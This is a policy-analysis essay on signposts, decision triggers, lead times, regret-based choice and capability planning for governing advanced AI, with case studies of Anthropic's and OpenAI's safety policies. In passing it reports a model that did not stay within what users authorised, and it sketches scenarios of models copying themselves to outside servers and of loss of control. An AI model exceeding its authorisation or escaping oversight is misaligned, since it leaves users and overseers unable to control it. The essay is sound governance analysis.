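A test saturates when the best systems all score too high for it to be useful in comparing them. MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted 14 months. Saturation is at least visible, and planners can use it as a signpost itself if a harder test is ready by then.

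It is harder to notice when a test becomes a target. Developers want high scores and may train on similar questions, or on the questions themselves. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen the test in training. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversation and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but the version it released was substantially different. In both cases the score went up without a matching gain in what the signpost was meant to track.

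Many signposts also come from people with a stake in the results. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day the company announced a new model's results. Companies also report on their own research speed, and they could gain from exaggerating it to investors or playing it down to regulators. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the answers took little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. METR estimated that the company as a whole was working about 2 times faster.

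### Several signs, hidden tests and outside measurement

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one. Six independent signs, each with a 90% chance of appearing in one scenario and 60% in another, are together slightly stronger evidence than one sign with chances of 90% and 10%. But AI signposts are seldom independent. Nvidia's data-centre sales partly consist of capital spending by the companies that buy its chips. Anthropic reported in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model that progress had sped up 1.7 times, and METR's figure, which included newer unreleased models, was 1.9. Both rest on Anthropic's benchmark index, so a planner should count them as one sign.

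Signs can also conflict, and Snyder thinks those of the past six months often do. Some of the conflict disappears when each sign is matched with the question it helps answer. For example, faster research at Anthropic is evidence about capability and slow uptake among American firms is evidence about adoption, so both could be true if capability has advanced faster than adoption.

Held-out tests, whose questions developers never see, are harder to train for. Sarma and colleagues also suggest tests that change every month or generate new questions as they run. Hidden tests can still saturate, though, and their scores still depend on how the test is run. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, used hidden tasks, and the best score at launch was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on one with memory-management features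 that OpenAI had designed. Whether a signpost set at 90% had been reached would therefore depend on which setup the planner had chosen.

Outside measurement is the best check on companies' self-interested reporting, but outsiders need the company's permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the deepest example so far. Four researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to unreleased models, and that access mattered. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a planner who saw only public models could still have claimed that the rate of progress was unchanged apart from one jump, but that the internal models made this claim untenable.

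Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. However, METR did publish a conclusion that alarmed many people, and it had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made.

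The redactions matter most for the question of what caused Anthropic's acceleration, because the answer would help separate two scenarios. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and credits most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. If METR is right, better AI produces better AI, and that loop could lead to Take-Off. If the economists are right, progress should slow when investors stop paying. METR also concedes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. The public evidence isn't enough to show which explanation is right, so a planner should watch what happens to research speed in the first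 year that spending growth falls.

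## Decision triggers: when to act, who acts, and whether triggers hold

A signpost becomes a decision trigger when a named party has agreed in advance how to respond to it. Ministers who settle a trigger before a crisis don't have to argue about it during one, as long as the trigger is clear enough to apply and the party still follows it when it is met.

### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger answers seven questions. The answers below are invented, for a government worried about AI models that copy themselves to rented servers.

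| Part | Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | What does somebody measure? | How often a model copies itself to an outside server in a standard test |
| Value | What result counts? | Half of all attempts |
| Verifier | Who confirms it? | A public testing institute with access to unreleased models |
| Decider | Who must act on it? | The technology minister, within 14 days |
| Action | What happens? | The developer must run the model only on computers with no internet connection |
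| Lead time | How long until the action works? | Six weeks |
| End | When does it stop? | When the model fails a repeat test, or after six months unless the minister renews the order |

The verifier and the decider should be different people, and neither should lose money when the trigger fires. A developer that tests its own model and then decides whether the result counts has a financial incentive to conclude that it doesn't.

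It also helps to decide in advance what to do if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe security alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the agents running. If staff had to prove an alert was real before stopping the agents, the agents would keep running during the debate.

The condition for ending a restriction is the easiest part of a trigger to forget. OpenAI decided for itself when its September training pause should end, and told the public only afterwards. Without an agreed end condition, a restriction can also continue after the reason for it has gone.

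### Triggers that reopen a plan

Some triggers commit people only to reconsidering their forecasts. *Preparing for the Age of AI*, from the German non-profit appliedAI Institute, assigns probabilities to three projections for the next three years: a plateau in AI capability (5%), progress at the recent pace (50%) and acceleration (45%). It lists eight kinds of event that would lead the institute to re-estimate these probabilities, such as a METR time horizon above 24 hours, a government halt to advanced AI development, or a major manufacturer deploying more than 50,000 humanoid robots. After such an event, staff collect the evidence within two weeks, revise the probabilities, and publish an explanation if any has moved by more than five percentage points. They also scan for news every month, review the estimates every quarter and rewrite the document every year, so they still notice changes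 that trip no trigger.

The five-point rule is more sensitive for some projections than for others. Acceleration passes 50% after any sign more than 1.22 times as likely under acceleration as under the other two projections, which is weak evidence. A plateau passes 10% only after a sign about 2.1 times as likely under a plateau as under the others, and since it starts at 5%, it can never fall by more than five points.

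Several of the triggers are loose. One requires "multiple labs" to report that AI writes most of their code, but the document already gives a figure of about 90% for Anthropic, so one more company might be enough. The horizon trigger is set above 16 hours, the most METR could reliably measure with the tasks it used for most of 2026. Loose triggers do little harm here, because a false alarm takes up two weeks of analysts' time. They would matter much more if they stopped a company from selling its product.

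### Army plans, Dutch floods and if-then commitments

Triggers of this second kind go back at least to assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, mark those that could fail during the plan's life, and choose a signpost for each. They then prepare shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which help if it fails. For example, a health ministry's plan might assume that a doctor reviews every AI diagnosis. The signpost could be the average time doctors spend on each review, a shaping action would be a legal minimum review time, and a hedging action would be insurance for patients harmed by unreviewed diagnoses.

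Dutch flood planners work out how much the sea can rise before each defence stops meeting its standard, and then when that would happen under each climate scenario. People who disagree about the climate can then compare the dates they expect, and the planners can set out which measure comes next and how long it takes to build.

The Netherlands also has a trigger for immediate action at the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam, which closes when its computer forecasts water about three metres above the national reference level. The trigger works because engineers measure water level the same way every time, forecasts are good a few hours ahead, and a mistaken closure does little more than delay shipping. AI tests rarely have any of these advantages.

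AI developers apply the idea through if-then commitments, which are promises to take specified safeguards if an AI system shows a specified capability. Mengesha and colleagues say the appeal of these commitments is that they fix who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

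The developers still choose their own thresholds, however. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody outside them can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want governments to verify and enforce the commitments, and to decide well before a threshold is crossed which official would act and with what authority and staff.

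### The lead-time sum

A trigger has to come before the danger by at least the lead time, the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of human work, and the government's response takes a year (*L* = 365 days). If the horizon doubles every *d* days, the trigger should be set at 160 / 2^(*L*/*d*) hours.

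| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Where the trigger belongs | Could METR read it with its earlier tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's January estimate of the pace since 2024) | 4.1 | 9 hours | Yes |
| Four months (later estimates) | 3 | 20 hours | No |
| 207 days (close to the pace since 2019) | 1.8 | 47 hours | No |

Only the 9-hour trigger was usable under METR's 16-hour measurement ceiling, and Claude Mythos Preview had already passed it by May 2026. The longer tasks in METR's November update may make a 20-hour trigger usable.

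If planners guess the doubling time wrong, they will act too late or too early. If they assume 207 days and it is actually 89, the horizon goes from 47 hours to 160 in about five months, and the response arrives seven months late. If they assume 89 days and it is actually 207, they start about 16 months earlier than necessary. The 160-hour danger threshold is also a guess. If the danger begins at 80 hours and the doubling time is four months, the response is four months late.

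The lead time should also include delays in measurement. If METR takes two months to publish a result, the lead time becomes 14 months, and the trigger for a four-month doubling time drops from 20 hours to 14. A government can shorten the lead time by preparing in advance. If parliament has already passed the necessary law and the response takes only two months, the trigger can be set at 113 hours, by which time ministers would know far more about whether 160 was the right figure. It therefore makes sense to attach the cheap, slow steps, such as drafting a bill, to an early trigger and the costly ones, such as using the law against a company, to a late one.

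### The cost-loss rule

Lead time determines the latest moment to act, but not whether acting is worthwhile. Weather forecasters have long used the cost-loss rule for that decision. Under this rule, a fruit grower should protect the orchard if the chance of frost exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. If it works only half the time, it prevents an average loss of 10, so the threshold rises to 10%.

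A planner can combine this rule with the diagnostic value of a signpost. If the threshold for acting is 10%, a planner who estimates a 2% chance that the danger is real would not act. A sign that is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise the estimate to about 16%, and the planner should then act. A sign that is 1.5 times as likely would raise it only to 3%.

The threshold also depends on who bears the cost and the damage. A company that bears the whole cost of a precaution but only a tenth of the damage compares a cost of 1 with a loss of 2, so it should wait until the chance of disaster is 50%, even if the precaution always works. If a pause by one company prevents only a tenth of the danger, because its rivals carry on, the threshold for society is also 50%. When both are true, the company's threshold is 500%, so it would never pause, however likely the disaster.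 Triggers that developers set for themselves will therefore tend to come too late or be dropped.

The cost and the loss are hard to estimate. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument for erring on the side of preparation, which is that an unprepared government faces severe and obvious harm, while one that prepared too early has only paid sooner for expertise it would want anyway. They reply that the costs of early rules are real but hard to see. Such rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, block defensive uses of AI and put researchers off projects, and nobody counts the projects that never start. If the true cost is 4 and not 1, the thresholds above quadruple. Sarma and colleagues also warn that anyone can defend almost any spending by pointing to a catastrophe, and the rule has this weakness. With a cost of 1 and a loss of a million, it recommends acting on a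 one-in-a-million chance, which nobody can estimate.

The rule also leaves out the option of acting later. If better evidence will arrive in six months and there will still be time to respond, waiting can be better even when the probability is above the threshold.

### When Anthropic's trigger fired, and when Anthropic removed it

Anthropic has the longest-running if-then commitment in AI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

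In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which mainly protect against people with modest skills using AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that when it could not be sure a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. It credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous content. In this case, a rule set in advance did shape the company's actions. Anthropic had already described the safeguards in detail, could build them alone, and found the cost reasonable.

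The later levels had none of these advantages, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, giving three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were out before such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, which an earlier RAND study had called "currently not possible".

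Competition was behind much of this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In cost-loss terms, Anthropic was arguing that its own pause would prevent too little of the danger. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. By its own account, it knew then that it could not meet the highest levels alone, and hoped that governments would have joined in by the time those levels mattered. The pledge therefore depended on a forecast of government action that proved wrong.

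Anthropic replaced the rule with a fresh judgement before any model had forced a pause. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. "Worthless" goes too far, given the safeguards of 2025. But a company that can rewrite its own trigger will be most tempted to do so when obeying it becomes expensive, and outsiders should plan for that.

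Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps thresholds but changes what happens when they are met. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if progress is at twice the rate expected without much help from AI and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without it, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend points to further acceleration.

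Anthropic is already at or near this threshold. Its own estimate of its acceleration is 1.7 times, short of double, while METR's is about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR is also unsure whether its comparison period was unusually slow, which matters because the threshold requires a comparison with the fastest period. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't. The policy specifies how many model generations the baseline must cover and distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers, but the answer still depends on an uncertain estimate.

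### Astra, its successor and the November delay

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. The April 2025 version requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out its next model, Astra, reaching Critical for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named the model its first at that level. Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities.

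The threshold OpenAI had already published gave it a reason to stop some work on a mere possibility and to limit what it released. The other decisions depended on judgement at the time. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, decided that the safeguards were sufficient and earned the revenue from the release. In August, Axios had reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the company was revising the rules in the same weeks that it was applying them.

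OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later in September appears to have rested on judgement rather than a preset trigger. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. The reports mention no threshold, and OpenAI's levels would have supplied no obvious one, because they rank models by capability and this problem was with the model's behaviour. OpenAI's second training pause had begun about a week earlier, and the incident behind it probably made the company's leaders more cautious.

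Anthropic then slowed down without a trigger too. On 30 November it said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as a proactive step, not a reaction to a particular risk. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up a promise to pause because its rivals might not do the same, yet it now delayed on its own for six weeks. The two decisions are consistent, since a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt, but the delay shows that concern about rivals does not rule out every unilateral pause.

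The same announcement included a new rule that Anthropic must wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. This trigger needs no disputed measurement, because anybody inside the company can tell when a model has finished training, but it makes a harmless model wait as long as a dangerous one. By contrast, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That may well be sincere, but as a trigger it lacks an observable condition, someone to verify it and a date.

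### The trip-wire dispute

RAND's advice on triggers looks contradictory at first. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues ask for concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help. In a later chapter, they caution against presenting indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, arguing that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance at the time, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

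Most of the contradiction disappears if we separate triggers for action from triggers for revisiting a plan. The summary's examples only require planners to revise their assumptions about timing, while the warning is about committing to a response. But even triggers for revisiting a plan have to be measurable. A project of two working weeks corresponds to a horizon of 80 hours, five times the longest METR could reliably measure when the advice appeared.

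The evidence Sarma and colleagues give does not fully support their warning. They note that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated one benchmark after another without any dramatic change in policy. But no government had promised to act when a model passed a law exam, so this only shows that capability milestones don't produce action by themselves. Anthropic's record is better evidence, because the company made a promise and withdrew it, partly for the reasons Sarma and colleagues give.

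The same record also contains the best argument for triggers. The safeguards of May 2025 came into force on ambiguous evidence, when an organisation without a rule would find it easiest to wait. An automatic response therefore seems reasonable where the action is specified, not too burdensome and within the power of whoever must take it, and where doubt counts in favour of acting. Where the action is drastic or needs other parties to join in, a trigger can still require a named person to decide by a fixed date and publish the reasons.

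### Bargaining over a line nobody can see

If several companies or countries must hold back together, uncertainty about where the danger begins can stop them from doing so. Economists have tested this with laboratory games about climate change. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when uncertainty about the threshold is small, but that cooperation would collapse once uncertainty passes a certain level.

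In their game, each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every player lost €15. When the threshold was known to be 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, from 135 to 165 or from 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss. When the range was 145 to 155, four groups in ten avoided it.

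The prices explain most of this. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 lost. If the threshold is known and the group is exactly on it, that one chip costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, buying one fewer raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, for an expected loss of €0.15, so cheating is profitable. It is still profitable with a range of 20 chips, where the expected loss is €0.75, but not with a range of 10, where it is €1.50. The break-even range is about 16 chips. Uncertainty about the size of the damage does much less harm than uncertainty about where it starts, as the two economists had found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

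Later warnings help only a little. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 40 groups of six played a similar game over ten rounds. Some groups began with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240 and learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to within 30% of the expected threshold didn't help, while narrowing it to within 10% made disaster less likely, but not reliably. In experiments of this kind, players also tend to pledge less than they propose and then pay less than they pledge. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did particularly badly when they did not even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds.

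That last condition is the usual one in AI. METR's estimates for a single model, for example, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Students playing for a few euros are a poor proxy for governments, and a handful of AI companies that meet repeatedly may cooperate better than strangers do. Still, the experiments suggest that a warning such as "we may be near the danger point" will not keep parties to an agreement.

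Governments could instead agree on a limit they set themselves, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run. Everyone can know exactly where that limit is, even if nobody knows where the danger begins. But exceeding it brings no automatic loss, so someone has to inspect and impose a penalty. In his essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. A law could supply the penalty within one country, but an agreement between the United States and China would still need someone to inspect and enforce it.

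### Security triggers and jobs triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend a different kind of evidence for each domain. They argue that security measures should respond to the capabilities a model has demonstrated, before anyone sells it. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is already a concern in the laboratory, so governments need testers with access to unreleased systems. The July attack on Hugging Face supports this, since an unreleased model did most of the damage. They add that a new capability matters to the extent that it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, which real-world obstacles may prevent, and this makes the triggers harder to write. They want no trigger for innovation policy, because research programmes take years to mature, computing infrastructure is slow to buy and build, and stopping and starting is costly.

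For jobs, Sarma and colleagues suggest waiting for measurable effects such as job losses, falling wages or rising productivity. This avoids spending on a disruption that may not come. It also suits a future in which developers keep very capable AI in the laboratory, where a capability trigger would fire even though nobody was losing work. But they acknowledge that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, and that displacement could be sudden. Governments would therefore have to use AI capability to decide when to build these programmes, and observed job losses to decide when to activate them.

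American law already has a trigger of this second sort. In its basic form, a state's unemployed workers get extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% above its level in the previous two years. The rate is an official measure, and payments start without a new vote and stop automatically when the rate falls back. This trigger would still miss much of the early damage from AI. The appliedAI Institute cites falls of 6% to 20% in employment among workers in their twenties in the most exposed office jobs since late 2022, but graduates who never find a first job usually can't claim benefits, so the rate would not count them.

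## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

A trigger determines when a government acts, but ministers still have to choose the action. If they can't agree which scenario is most likely, they can look for a robust option, an action that does acceptably well in all or most of the scenarios. A robust option may be the best choice in only one scenario, or in none. It may also differ from the option with the best average result, which can be disastrous in one scenario.

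### Regret, worked through

In this invented example, a government scores how three policies would turn out in three futures. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means serious harm. The regrets are in brackets. Waiting means doing nothing until the risks are clearer. Building capacity means hiring experts, setting up a testing institute and drafting laws. Emergency measures are strict controls on AI companies, starting now.

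| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (3) | −20 (26) | 26 |
| Build capacity | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | 0 (6) | 6 |
| Emergency measures | 0 (10) | 5 (2) | 6 (0) | 10 |

Regret is the difference between what an option yields in a scenario and what the best option would have yielded there. In the slow future, waiting yields the most, 10, so building capacity has a regret of 3. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest, which here is building capacity.

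The ministers need probabilities to find the option with the highest average score. Suppose they agree that continued progress has a 30% chance but disagree about how to split the other 70%. If *t* is the chance of take-off, waiting averages 8.2 − 30*t*, building capacity 7 − 7*t*, and emergency measures 1.5 + 6*t*. Waiting has the highest average only if *t* is below about 5%, and emergency measures only if it is above about 42%. An adviser who puts *t* at 10% and one who puts it at 40% can both support building capacity. An adviser who puts it at 3% would wait, despite the 3% chance of scoring −20, because waiting averages 7.3 and building capacity averages 6.8.

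### How a new option can reverse the choice

Suppose we add a secure state laboratory for controlling very advanced AI to the options. It is useful only if AI takes off, so its payoffs in the three scenarios are 0, 0 and 20. The best available payoff in a take-off rises from 6 to 20, which adds 14 to the take-off regret of every other option. The largest regret is now 40 for waiting, 20 for building capacity, 14 for emergency measures and 10 for the laboratory, so the laboratory is the choice under the rule. Emergency measures also now rank above building capacity, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

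The standard objection to minimax regret is that removing one option can change how the rule ranks the others. If ministers choose the laboratory and parliament refuses to fund it, the ministers might turn to their second choice, emergency measures. But if they remove the laboratory from the list and apply the rule again, the result is building capacity.

An adviser could exploit this by proposing a more wasteful laboratory with payoffs of −10, −10 and 20. Its largest regret is 20, so the rule would never pick it, but adding it to the list changes the rule's choice from building capacity to emergency measures.

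The rule's defenders can reply that if the government could build the laboratory, it loses something in a take-off by not building it. That is fair, so the list should contain only options the government could carry out. It also helps to remove each option in turn and see whether the choice changes.

Another approach, called satisficing, is to set a minimum acceptable score and count the scenarios in which each option reaches it. With a minimum of 6, building capacity passes in two scenarios and every other option passes in one, and adding the laboratory doesn't change the other options' counts. But with a minimum of 5, emergency measures tie with building capacity, so the ministers would be arguing about the minimum instead of the list of options. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, suggest defending satisficing by comparing it to approval voting, in which people can vote for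 as many candidates as they like. Each scenario is treated as a voter who approves every option that is good enough.

### Robust decision making by computer

Real decisions involve far more than three possible futures. Robust decision making, RAND's computer method for testing policies, scores each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) says the method aims for better decisions rather than better predictions.

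Mogensen and Thorstad explain the steps through Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of when governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as tax carbon. Robalino and Lempert simulated many different people and firms deciding how much energy to use, with these decisions affecting the economy and later decisions. They then chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.

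The researchers gave each of the model's many uncertain inputs a plausible range. For example, the effect of energy costs on economic growth could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1 on the usual scale. The ranges allowed too many combinations to run, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent the rest. The researchers then found the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied only those, and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting future.

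They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and the new technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned about it. They also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy, and the combined policy was better when both serious climate damage and these effects of scale and learning were at least moderately likely. The last step is to search the full range of inputs for futures in which the recommended policy fails, and to improve the policy if any are found.

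*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using existing software to do the same for AI governance across thousands of generated scenarios. The obstacle is modeling what the policies would do. Climate economists can simulate a carbon tax, but GATE, the AI investment model, leaves out accidents, so researchers can't use it to simulate how a testing institute or an emergency law would perform. They have therefore asked people to rate AI policies against scenarios instead.

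### Twenty policies for Europe

CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies that CFG tested against its five scenarios. CFG started with more than forty candidates, drawn mainly from its scenario work and an earlier paper on Europe's position in AI. Each policy it chose had to be useful in several scenarios, concrete enough to carry out, and compatible with the rest.

Seven CFG staff members independently rated each candidate policy's urgency, political tractability and difficulty from 1 to 3. They judged robustness without a numerical scale, by considering how each policy would do in the five scenarios and noting where it would be especially valuable or might backfire. They also stated how confident they were in recommending each policy, and each chose a personal top ten. CFG kept the twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten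 votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more scorers saw serious downsides in particular scenarios, but a flag did not rule the policy out.

The twenty policies include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure from hackers, and creating a "CERN for AI", a research institution that several governments would run together. They also include a single European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. CFG considers the capital market critical in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios, essential in Take-off, important in Diplomacy, and valuable but less urgent in Plateau. It also gives this policy the lowest score for political tractability and the highest for difficulty, because 27 countries would have to harmonise their insolvency laws and financial supervision.

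Ten of the twenty policies are not specific to AI. This is partly an advantage, since Europe would benefit from a better capital market even if AI stalled. But the ratings don't show whether a policy is the best use of a limited budget. A policy can be valuable in all five scenarios and still have high regret in each if the same money and political effort would have achieved more elsewhere.

CFG also says governments should not adopt the policies selectively, because they work as a system and a missing part can undermine the whole. But it concedes that its scoring did not capture how the policies depend on one another. If the capital market policy fails politically, the scores don't show which of the other nineteen are still worth having.

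CFG's published ranking is not fully consistent either. Its summary and conclusion each list six policies as very urgent, but only four appear in both. The conclusion drops hiring experts and researching how to make models harder to misuse, and adds simpler digital rules and a stronger European position in chips. The scenarios, the candidate policies and all seven scorers came from CFG or its earlier work, so a second panel from outside would be a useful check.

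### Rating what a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning starts from what an organisation must be able to do, whatever the threat. Defence ministries and emergency planners already use it. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI crises in August 2026, using a grid to rate each government capability in each scenario.

Their scenarios cover four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and hacking. For each threat they chose three yes/no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a published scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fitted, they took the most severe. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

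Each of the 65 capabilities pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The raters answered three yes/no questions, which the paper calls gates, and used two three-point scales.

| Criterion | Question | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? | Yes or no |
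| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, because nothing can replace it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities | What harm would using it do? | 1 (only cost and effort) to 3 (severe) |

Governments want different things from a capability, so the team turned five possible aims into decision rules. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes.

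| Rule | What a capability needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 2 or less |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of 2 or less |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, in scenarios that threaten human existence |

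In an invented example, raters judge the power to cut a runaway model off from its rented servers to be applicable and necessary. They score its effectiveness at 3 and, because other customers lose service, its externalities at 2. It passes the no-regret, decisive-only and load-bearing rules but fails do-no-harm. The no-regret rule is looser than zero regret in the earlier table, because a capability passes it by helping without severe harm, even if another would have helped much more.

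The team ran out of staff time after rating only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The full grid has 1,820 cells, with up to five judgements in each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. Under the decisive-only rule, containing deployed AI systems ranked highest, passing in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions passed in only one of the 28 scenarios (4%).

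All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation before the crisis. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for hacking, where existing institutions can handle more of the response. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 in working order, and the chances were independent, it would have a 28% chance of having them all.

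Mengesha and colleagues conclude that coordination should come first. Governments could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps cost little. The researchers suggest that if the decision rules still favor the same actions in a fuller study, a government could act before settling its attitude to risk.

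That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five rules accept any capability with an effectiveness of 2, so they should often agree, and the one rule that requires a 3 ranked a different capability first. The rating method also favours coordination, because raters assumed that any capabilities depending on the one they were rating already existed. Mobilising institutions therefore got credit for helping a containment effort that most governments could not carry out. In a loss-of-control crisis that needs 12 capabilities, a government with excellent coordination and no means of containment might achieve very little. Naming a lead institution is still worth doing because it costs little, but the pilot does not show that the lack of one is the most important gap.

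The team acknowledges other weaknesses. It does not hold the results strongly, because they come from an underpowered set of ratings. Where no government has used a capability, its effectiveness is an informed guess, and a different team would have drawn up different scenarios. The ratings describe a generic competent government, so each country would have to audit the capabilities it has. They show how capabilities rank and which ones a government should hold, but not how to divide a budget among them or when to pay for them.

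### Leaving out the weights

Neither CFG nor Mengesha and colleagues gave their scenarios probabilities, so the mix of scenarios determines the weighting, as it did in the American planning set dominated by terrorism. In the invented example, equal weights give averages of 4.7 for building capacity, 3.7 for emergency measures and −2 for waiting. If the planners add a second take-off scenario with the same payoffs but a different storyline, emergency measures average 4.25 and building capacity 3.5, so the order changes without any new information about AI.

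Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only each action's largest regret, so duplicate scenarios make no difference. But leaving out a scenario can change which action is chosen. If the planners drop the slow future, as the British health department did when it adapted the government's set, the largest regrets become 26 for waiting, 6 for building capacity and 2 for emergency measures. Emergency measures are then chosen because the slow future was the only one in which they did badly.

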